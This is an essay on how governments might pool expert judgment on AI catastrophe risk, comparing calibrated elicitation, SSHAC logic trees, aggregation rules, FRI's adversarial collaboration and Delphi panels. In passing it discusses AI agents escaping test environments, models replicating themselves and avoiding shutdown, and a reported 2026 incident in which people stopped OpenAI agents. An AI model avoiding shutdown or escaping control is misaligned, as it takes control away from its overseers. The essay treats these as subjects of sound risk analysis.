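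Cooke and colleagues tested whether the best experts had only been lucky by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95 percent of its shuffled versions in two or three studies. It did so in 20. In perhaps one panel in five, the differences could still have been only noise. Cooke also invented the method he is testing, and its weights can be unstable in a single study. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, seven experts' weights ranged from zero to the whole panel's vote, depending on which 13 of the 16 questions the analysts used.

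A more basic result from the same paper applies even when the analyst doesn't test the experts. Suppose one expert's 90 percent range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as theirs but almost certainly wrong in both experts' view. Averaging their probabilities instead keeps both opinions and spreads the result between 0 and 11. In the salmonella example, 200 samples had tested positive. The average of the 48 experts' middle values was 533, while the middle value of their averaged probabilities was close to 200.

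### Seed questions for harms without precedent

Colson and Cooke (2018) note in *Expert Elicitation* that people turn to expert judgment when other data do not exist, which is also when it is hardest to check. In the ice sheet study, the researchers could at least ask about measurements of real ice, though they spent more time agreeing on the best seed questions than producing them. The researchers included Michael Oppenheimer, a critic of the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range. The panel's pooled judgment was that a sea-level rise of more than 2 meters by 2100 is plausible under severe warming.

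Researchers cannot test experts on past AI takeovers, because there have been none. The nearest substitutes are questions about AI that will soon have answers. A panel on biological weapons could predict what share of novices will complete a laboratory task with a chatbot's help, before researchers publish the trial. A panel on loss of control could predict how often next month's agents will break out of a test environment. The results would at least show which experts are overconfident.

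One question of this kind already has an answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran a tournament in which AI specialists competed with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, mostly political, a year or two ahead. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, earlier than either group expected. The superforecasters, who were also the less worried group, were further off. A single question should not count for much, and skill at predicting what a model can do may not carry over to predicting whether people will keep control of it.

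Calibration is also harder to check for rare events. Suppose an expert says 1 percent whenever the true chance is 0.1 percent. Over 100 such questions, the expert expects one event and there will probably be none, but that result would be unsurprising even if 1 percent were correct. Ten or twenty seed questions can reveal gross overconfidence, but they cannot show whether someone's 1 percent should have been 0.1 percent, and many decisions about AI precautions depend on that difference.

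### Earthquakes and the range of defensible views

Nuclear engineers in the United States ran into a related problem in the 1980s, when two large studies of earthquake hazard at power plants in the eastern part of the country produced very different averages. For one of the studies, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked five experts how strongly the ground would shake. One expert's model predicted far stronger shaking than the others', which raised the average at many sites.

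The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other sponsors set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure in 1997 that still bears its name. The procedure has four levels of effort, and the upper two are for facilities such as nuclear plants. A typical third-level study has three workshops. At the first, scientists identify the most important questions and the relevant data. At the second, proponents of rival models defend them and question one another. A small team of evaluators then builds a logic tree, giving a weight to each interpretation that survived the questioning. At the third workshop, the team presents its draft for criticism. A separate review panel watches throughout and can object if the team ignores a serious view or gives poor reasons for a weight.

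The evaluators must capture the "center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is what the evidence best supports, the body is the spread where most of the weight lies, and the range includes the extremes that a competent scientist could still defend. An evaluator who has spent a career arguing for one model signs a statement that the whole distribution is fair, but does not have to give up that model or agree that a rival's model is true.

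That is close to agreement on possibility. A skeptic about AI could help build such a tree and include a branch on which agents escape control, while giving it little weight. The ten experts whose estimates ran from 3 to 90 percent would give a ministry a recorded range and the reasons for both ends, which is more useful than "low confidence". Whoever drafts a trigger rule would still have to choose which part of the distribution counts. If one defensible branch above the threshold is enough, the most worried expert decides the outcome. The rule could instead require, for example, that branches above the threshold carry at least a fifth of the total weight.

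The procedure has weaknesses that would be worse for AI. It doesn't test evaluators with seed questions, and Cooke and colleagues' results suggest that many evaluators would fail such a test. It often takes years. Earthquake scientists, unlike people assessing AI risk, can check parts of their models against instrument records of thousands of tremors. US nuclear regulators base their decisions mainly on the mean hazard, so one alarming branch can still strongly influence the number they use.

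### Five experts and a 1 percent bar

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of some AI catastrophe at 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10 and 30 percent. The threshold is 1 percent, roughly the probability at which the $200 million testing program breaks even. Whether the panel meets the threshold depends on how the ministry combines the estimates. The last two columns of the table show the results if one expert gives a more extreme estimate.

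| Method | Result | Meets the bar? | If the lowest estimate were 0.0000001% | If the highest estimate were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5% | Yes | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| Median (the middle estimate) | 2% | Yes | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 2.0% | Yes | 0.12% | 2.5% |
| Minimum | 0.1% | No | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |

One very worried expert can raise the mean a lot. If four experts said 0.1 percent and one said 30 percent, the mean would be about 6 percent, and the program would go ahead because of one person's estimate. A single dismissive expert can pull the geometric mean below the threshold. The median is the hardest for one person to move, which also makes it a good defense against strategic answers, but it ignores how worried the worried experts are.

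People often support a precaution by saying that "even skeptics concede" the danger. As a decision rule, this requires unanimity, not just broad support. If every expert must put the danger above the threshold, only the lowest estimate matters. On this panel, the experts at 0.1 and 0.5 percent would each block the program, however much the three who put the chance at 2 percent or more raised their estimates.

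Unanimity also gets harder as a panel grows. Suppose each qualified expert has a 90 percent chance of agreeing that a danger deserves a response, independently of the others. A panel of five will agree unanimously 59 percent of the time, a panel of 12 only 28 percent, and a panel of 40, the size of the UN's, between 1 and 2 percent. Requiring only ten votes out of 12 raises that panel's chance from 28 to 89 percent. If the panel includes more than two skeptics, at least one skeptic must still agree, but no single member can block a decision.

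Asking experts about possibility rather than probability also helps. The expert who puts the probability at 0.1 percent may think the loss would be $1 trillion rather than $100 billion, which would be enough to justify the testing program. An analyst who records only the probability will count this expert as an opponent.

### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough attempt to find out what AI skeptics accept was an adversarial collaboration that FRI ran in April and May 2023. In this method, opponents work together, with neutral moderators, to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The eleven participants who were concerned about AI were mostly safety researchers, and the organizers found them partly through staff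 at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction, as well as a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

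The two sides barely moved. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI was getting from governments and the public after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle, since each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would. Such results are not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their own collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34 percent described a change, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers.

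The two groups disagreed about more than AI. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics distrusted for making predictions.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. The crux that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance and the median skeptic 1 percent. On average, the answer should narrow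 the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Most of that narrowing comes from the case in which METR finds no such abilities and the concerned participants lower their estimates slightly.

If METR did find these abilities, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. That would still be far from the other side's view, but it would meet the 1 percent bar. A trigger rule can use a conditional statement like this. Skeptics who will not support a measure today can say in advance which finding would change that, and evaluators can look for it. The OpenAI incident of summer 2026 does not clearly count as such a finding, because people stopped the agents.

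The other cruxes show how hard it will be to choose judges whom both sides accept. Of the possible developments before 2030, skeptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the concerned group would learn most from well-known alignment researchers becoming less worried. If at least three of five named researchers said they had halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 percent, while the median skeptic's would not change.

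### What the skeptics conceded

The two groups were much closer on questions other than extinction in this century. The table gives each group's median answer to each separate question, so the rows do not add up exactly. "Severe harm" means that AI causes extinction, halves the human population, or brings average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% |
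| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm at some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

The 30 percent figure drew the most attention. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the point that "even some sceptics" see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. That is accurate, but it gives a government little reason to hurry. The median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, and three of the eleven skeptics said it never would. If the harm is centuries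 away, better evidence will probably come first, so under the break-even formula the probability must be higher for an expensive measure to be worth taking now. Forecasts over such a period are also close to guesswork, as many participants on both sides admitted.

The median skeptic gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity before 2100, roughly eight times the same group's figure for existential catastrophe, and a 7.6 percent chance that it would cause some severe harm by then. A ministry that acts only on risks of at least 1 percent could therefore reach different decisions from the same skeptics' forecasts, depending on whether it asked about extinction, mass death or a collapse in well-being. The skeptics also conceded that AI will probably become very powerful, but they doubted that it would develop goals that required killing people, that it could carry out such a plan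 quickly, and that society would fail to respond in time.

Several skeptics went further in discussion. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". A third thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. They came close to saying that governments cannot responsibly dismiss the danger. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, many of the skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

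But these are comments by individuals, under aliases, and nobody asked all eleven skeptics whether the danger was possible. The skeptics did not say which measures they would accept. The group was also small, and the organizers had chosen it partly for being collaborative, so harsher critics of AI risk may concede less. One skeptic, known as Claire, began with an estimate of 0.0000001 percent, so low that almost no rule based on the group's lowest estimate would lead to action. Yet when the organizers asked for the other side's best arguments, Claire's answer included preparing for "the absolute worst" because nobody knows what very advanced AI could do. Claire may not have found that argument convincing, but we cannot tell from the estimate alone whether Claire would have denied that the danger was a live possibility.

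FRI has since begun to survey a larger group repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the first results, from late 2025, specialists and superforecasters differed little on most questions about the coming years. Where they differed, the specialists tended to expect faster progress. Both groups expected less progress than the heads of leading AI companies did. Panelists also read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would eventually pick each as the best match. On average, the specialists expected 23 percent to pick the rapid scenario. Panelists had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, which may have pushed answers upward.

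These results fit the 2023 finding that the two camps' differences about the near future explain little of their disagreement about catastrophe. Because LEAP repeatedly asks the same people about events whose outcomes are soon known, it could also supply the seed questions that AI elicitation lacks. Its first results do not show whether the panel's skeptics think governments can dismiss the danger.

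### Whether the numbers are fit for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using any of these figures to restrict AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only a few ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Extinction by AI has no similar past events, and comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe today's technology rather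 than the systems people worry about.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts varies with their size. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

Only personal judgment remains, and the judgments are very far apart. In FRI's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero. A forecaster's record cannot settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. A judge would need about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to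 have a 95 percent chance of telling from their scores which forecaster is better. This is a serious problem for a rule with a 1 percent threshold, because the second forecaster's estimates would always meet it and no feasible track record would reveal why.

They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Casper and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction, citing research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for or taken money from big technology companies. The 2024 article that asked for a high standard of evidence had 17 authors, five of whom had industry ties that it did not disclose. We can't tell from either argument how large the net bias is,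 but both are reasons for a panel to publish its members' affiliations next to their estimates.

A political argument underlies the technical one. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count a risk estimate that its author cannot explain as such a belief. They do not object to forecasts of measurable milestones, or to policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

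A reader's comment under the essay replies that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know. They partly anticipate this objection by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable for a ban on publishing models. It is less persuasive against a duty to report incidents, which restricts freedom very little, and officials who adopt it must still judge how likely the harm is. An official who rejects a $20 billion pause has implicitly judged that the danger is below some level.

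Ajeya Cotra adds in her Planned Obsolescence post that "speculative" should not mean "dismissible", since Arrhenius's argument about carbon dioxide was speculative too.

The political objection applies less to agreement that a danger is possible than to a pooled probability. If the skeptics on a panel agree that a danger cannot responsibly be dismissed, at least some of the reasonable people best placed to reject that claim have accepted it, and nobody has had to accept anyone else's number. Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that a company outside the panel has not agreed to anything, and that a vague "cannot be dismissed" is as hard to justify as a percentage. The second reply is why the panel needs to publish its reasons as well as its vote.

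### Asking about evidence and ignorance separately

Another response is to keep the numbers but ask for more of them. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) starts with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. Only one face is certain to have a star, so "belief" in a star, in the technical sense, is one in six. Up to four faces could have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is four in six, and the gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance.

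Lohn would have experts divide their certainty into three shares that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Plausibility is the first share plus the third. The corresponding probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first two.

Lohn applies this to the starting medians from FRI's study, 0.1 and 25 percent. A skeptic might be 0.05 percent certain of catastrophe, 49.95 percent certain of safety and 50 percent ignorant, which gives a probability of 0.1 percent. A concerned expert might be 0.05 percent certain of catastrophe, 0.15 percent certain of safety and 99.8 percent ignorant, which gives 25 percent. The two would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it. The skeptic's plausibility for catastrophe would be about 50 percent, so the skeptic would hardly be dismissing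 the risk.

Nobody asked FRI's participants for these shares, so the example shows only what their answers might have meant. Their comments suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe. Lohn also warns that the new numbers, like the old ones, would be guesses about the unknowable, and that the formulas for combining them can give strange results. For example, one expert might be 15 percent certain of catastrophe and 85 percent certain of safety, and another 20 percent and 80 percent. One standard formula puts the combined plausibility of catastrophe at about 4 percent, while another, which treats the experts' conflict as ignorance, puts it at 32 percent.

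Plausibility alone would also be a poor threshold. Someone who knows nothing about a danger must give it a plausibility of 100 percent, so every unexplored fear would qualify. Birch rejects "not ruled out" as a standard for sentience for the same reason. The threshold would also have to use the belief figure, for instance by requiring some positive evidence as well as high plausibility. Even without a formula, Lohn's two extra questions, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against, would help a panel find out whether a low estimate comes from knowledge or from habit.

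### Common ground without a shared probability

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years and may destroy them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy. These views are about as far apart as any in the debate, but in November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor and several of the scenario's authors published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk listing points on which they agree. The article did not settle on a date for advanced AI or a probability of catastrophe.

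They did agree that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, and that people should not yet hand important decisions or critical systems over to AI. They agreed that transparency, audits and incident reporting are worthwhile, and that governments need the staff and skills to follow what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that it would be bad if a company secretly used AI to build ever more capable AI at great speed, and that governments should watch for this. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it will happen, but by asking governments to watch for it, they come close to treating it as a real possibility.

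The article does not support a pause, which Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose. Most of the shared measures would be useful even if the worst fears are wrong, so a skeptic gives up little by accepting them. Even so, the agreement shows that people can adopt such measures without first settling the dispute about probabilities.

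## Delphi panels, and the three procedures compared

In a Delphi panel, experts answer questions separately, as in an elicitation. The organizers then show them the group's answers and reasons, without names, and let them revise their own answers. This is meant to help experts learn from one another without deferring to the most senior or most talkative member.

### How a Delphi works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War. They had already tried combining the forecasts of horse-racing tipsters, which anyone could check within a day, but their later questions were harder to check. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment in which experts took the point of view of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take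 to cut American munitions output by a set amount. To get the most reliable consensus they could, the researchers gave the experts a series of questionnaires with feedback in between.

Helmer set out a version with four questionnaires in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967). Applied to AI, a panel of this kind might work as follows:

1. Each expert privately estimates the chance that an AI agent will resist shutdown for a month before 2030.
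2. The organizers report the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, and invite anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their estimate.
3. Everyone reads the anonymous defenses and answers again.
4. The organizers repeat the exchange until a stopping rule ends it, then publish a group score such as the median.

The stopping rule can be a fixed number of rounds or a test of whether answers are still changing. Without a rule, organizers can stop at whichever round suits them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a methods guide, recommends fixing the rule in advance and reporting who counted as an expert, how many participants dropped out, and which statistic defined consensus. Even then, according to the guide, a Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger".

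A Delphi panel can reach consensus simply because dissenters drop out. Suppose nine of twelve experts think a danger deserves a response, and the other three get tired of defending their view and leave. The last round is unanimous, although nobody has changed their mind. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) cites reports that more than 90 percent of participants left some studies. It also points out that organizers influence the result when they summarize the answers, because panelists react to the summary.

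### Accuracy or conformity

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that answers usually converged from round to round. But experts may converge because they have heard good arguments, or because they would rather not stand out. Helmer's procedure adds to the pressure not to stand out, since only people with unusual answers have to defend them. An expert whose answer is near the middle doesn't have to explain it, even if they haven't thought about the question.

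For a trigger rule, the difference could decide the outcome. The earlier panel of five, with estimates of 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10 and 30 percent, failed a unanimity rule with a 1 percent bar. Suppose the organizers show the experts the median, 2 percent, and each moves halfway toward it without learning anything new. The estimates become 1.05, 1.25, 2, 6 and 16 percent. All five now meet the bar, so the government could say that even the skeptics agree.

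RAND tested whether the rounds also made answers more accurate. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported experiments on questions of fact. More often than not, anonymous feedback improved a group's estimates, while face-to-face discussion made them worse.

RAND also published the method's best-known critic, Sackman, whose *Delphi Assessment* (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires, except as an informal exercise for generating ideas. He also objected that the answers of experts and laypeople were often indistinguishable.

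Twenty-five years later, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. In twelve studies, Delphi groups beat statistical groups, in which organizers simply combine separate answers; they lost in two and tied in two. They beat groups that talked freely in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They did not consistently beat other structured methods. The rounds therefore seem to help, but a count of wins does not show how much. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that such studies are few and often do not describe the conditions, which makes it hard to tell what improves accuracy.

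Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original idea, for example in the panelists' expertise and the feedback they get. They think a properly run panel might do better than the experiments suggest. They may be right, but for AI catastrophes, checking whether it did better would be as hard as checking the accuracy of an elicitation.

### Panels that look for disagreement

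Murray Turoff, a computer scientist, devised a version called the policy Delphi, in which the organizers try to draw out the strongest opposing views on a policy question instead of seeking consensus. He explains it in *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), a handbook he co-edited. Panelists rate each proposal for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and validity, so that a reader can see whether two of them disagree about the facts or about what they want.

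*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a policy Delphi on European AI governance, with 29 experts and two rounds in mid-2024. The researchers used the first round to find where the experts disagreed most, on subjects such as the risks of AI and gaps in EU rules, and asked them to justify their ratings in writing. The advantage of this method for a trigger rule is that skeptics can agree that a danger is possible without moving toward anyone else's estimate.

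The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is another variant that does not require agreement. Experts make private estimates, discuss the results, and estimate again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to AI and explicitly lets experts keep their first answer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used the method with nine cybersecurity experts. For a single model of a ransomware attack, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which meant 50 best guesses, each with upper and lower bounds, a level of confidence and a written reason. With two rounds, the process takes weeks or months.

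Language models could answer much faster than human panelists, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using them as the panel. They may help a ministry decide which questions to put to people. But a trigger that depends on agreement that a risk is possible gets its authority from the consent of people who doubt the danger, and a model playing a skeptic can't consent for them.

### The 2026 study of 24 AI risks

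*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest Delphi on AI risk so far. The study ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. They considered 24 risks, ranging from toxic content and environmental harm to misalignment.

Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The organizers invited 826 people from their own database or on other participants' recommendation, and 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 percent) finished all three rounds. That is a good completion rate for a Delphi, but the final averages would be too high if the most dismissive experts were the most likely to leave.

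For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments carry on as they are and add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

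Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities (12 percent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent), environmental harm (12 percent), inequality and unemployment (11 percent), and power centralization (11 percent). The table shows the chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

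| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts might be wrong or how much they disagree. An average of about 21.5 percent could mean that most experts said something close to that, or that a fifth of them said 80 percent and the rest said 7. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

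They tested for consensus on ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, but not on these figures. Consensus required at least 90 percent of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. By that test, the panel agreed for most risks that developers of general-purpose AI carry a high or primary responsibility. The panel's consensus therefore helps a trigger rule specify who should carry out the measure, but not whether the danger is large enough to trigger it.

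It is also unclear what the three rounds achieved. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings and all the written comments, at least some of them with an AI-generated summary. One expert raised several scores after reading arguments that competition leads to cutting corners on safety. Another wrote, "I stand by my prior estimates." But the paper describes such changes only through individual comments and does not report how much the averages or the spread moved, so a reader can't tell whether participants learned, conformed or mostly repeated their earlier answers. Those answers were already filled in each time, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

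### What the experts were counting

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. An expert could choose the top level for a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a total surveillance state, a continent-wide infrastructure collapse or a global breakdown of trust. Saeri and colleagues concede that these may not be equivalent, and that an authoritarian regime nobody can remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also admit that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

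Money was probably the easiest harm to measure. One participant thought AI-enabled scams already exceeded the catastrophic level, which they took to be $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The same participant asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The scale had no level for it because the organizers had raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion after a pilot test without filling the gap. A third participant asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI, a choice that could change an answer completely.

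For risks like these, a high percentage may partly reflect losses that are already happening. That could justify a policy against fraud, but it is little evidence about whether people will lose control of AI. Estimates also depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasting tournaments that defined it as at least 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

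The choice of panelists may also have raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practiced forecasters do. Participants rated severity only for risks in their own fields, which may concern them most. Between 34 and 163 experts judged each risk. When all 272 participants could choose their top three concerns from the full list, no risk got more than 26.8 percent.

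In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call their averages summaries of belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies", and describe 10 percent as a reference level rather than an objective threshold. But they argue in their discussion that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would probably require mitigation. That argument works only if the percentages are roughly right, and the footnote gives little reason to think they are. Peter Slattery, one of the lead researchers, makes a more defensible claim in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He says the team is not predicting these events, only reporting what experts think deserves attention now. That is close to saying the risks are live possibilities, though nobody asked the panel whether they are.

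### A bar that every risk clears

Even with mitigations, the panel put all 24 risks at 5 percent or more. A trigger rule with a 5 percent threshold would therefore set off 24 measures at once, and the finding would not help a government decide which to carry out first.

This may be acceptable for cheap measures. The invented $200 million testing program breaks even at a probability of about 1 percent if the loss is $100 billion, the study's financial threshold. Similar programs for every risk would cost $4.8 billion in total, and each would be worth its price if the percentages and the invented figures were right. The $20 billion pause breaks even at 67 percent, so it would not be worthwhile for any of the five risks in the table. A worse catastrophe would lower the break-even probability, but the study does not distinguish a $100 billion loss from the death of millions.

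A higher threshold would single out fewer risks, but not very reliably. At 20 percent, only "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" in the table would qualify, and both intervals extend well below 20 percent. The two categories also overlap. A model that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in both, so one danger could trigger two measures. For the same reason, a government should not combine the figures into one. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent, but MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) stresses that the risks are not independent.

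The average severity scores don't settle the order of the risks either. On a scale from 1 to 5, the top three tied at 3.49 and the fifth scored 3.44. It may be more useful to compare how much the experts expected mitigation to help. They thought it would cut the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, and by seven for power centralization. By this measure, competitive dynamics deserve as much attention as dangerous capabilities, although the experts thought them less likely to cause catastrophe without mitigation. The comparison is rough because "pragmatic mitigations" was left vague, so experts may have imagined different policies. The organizers also did not ask what any policy would cost.

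The survey would need narrower hypotheses to serve as a trigger. "AI-enabled cyberattacks will cause more than 10,000 deaths in one country before 2030" leaves much less room for interpretation than "weapons and cyberattacks", and a panel could judge it separately from financial losses.

### Three procedures and the cost of delay

The table compares the procedures as people usually run them.

| | What is agreed | How dissent is shown | Time to a result | Where the cost of delay enters | Typical error |
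|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC-style assessment | The text of a summary, and which findings the evidence supports | Rival views in the text; ratings of agreement and confidence | About six years for a main IPCC report; about one year for the AI reports | Authors may describe the effects of waiting; governments weigh them | Playing down extreme outcomes |
| Structured elicitation | The questions and the rules for combining answers | Each expert's estimates stay on record | Weeks to months; often years for an earthquake study | Usually afterward, when a ministry puts the estimates into a formula | False precision; a result that depends on how analysts combine estimates |
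| Delphi | A group rating or ranking after several rounds | The remaining spread and anonymous reasons | Weeks to months; nine months from first survey to publication in 2026 | Only if the questionnaire asks about it | Conformity; overstated risk if worried experts volunteer |

In the 2026 Delphi, Saeri and colleagues compared mitigation with no mitigation, but not prompt mitigation with delayed mitigation. A future panel could consider a third scenario in which governments adopt the same named measures two years late. Suppose the panel put the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe at 12 percent with prompt action and 16 percent with late action. Waiting would then add four percentage points to the risk, or $4 billion in expected losses, which a ministry could compare with the value of the evidence it hoped to gain by waiting. Experts in an elicitation could answer the same question, and an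 assessment panel could report the answers without recommending a policy.

A small Delphi panel run on Turoff's lines is the best candidate of the three for certifying agreement on possibility, provided the organizers change the final question. After exchanging their best arguments, panelists would vote on whether a government could responsibly plan as though the hypothesis were false. An elicitation could supply the probabilities a ministry needs to choose between a testing program and a pause. An IPCC-style panel is slower, so it could meet before the Delphi to settle the hypothesis and the standard it must meet.

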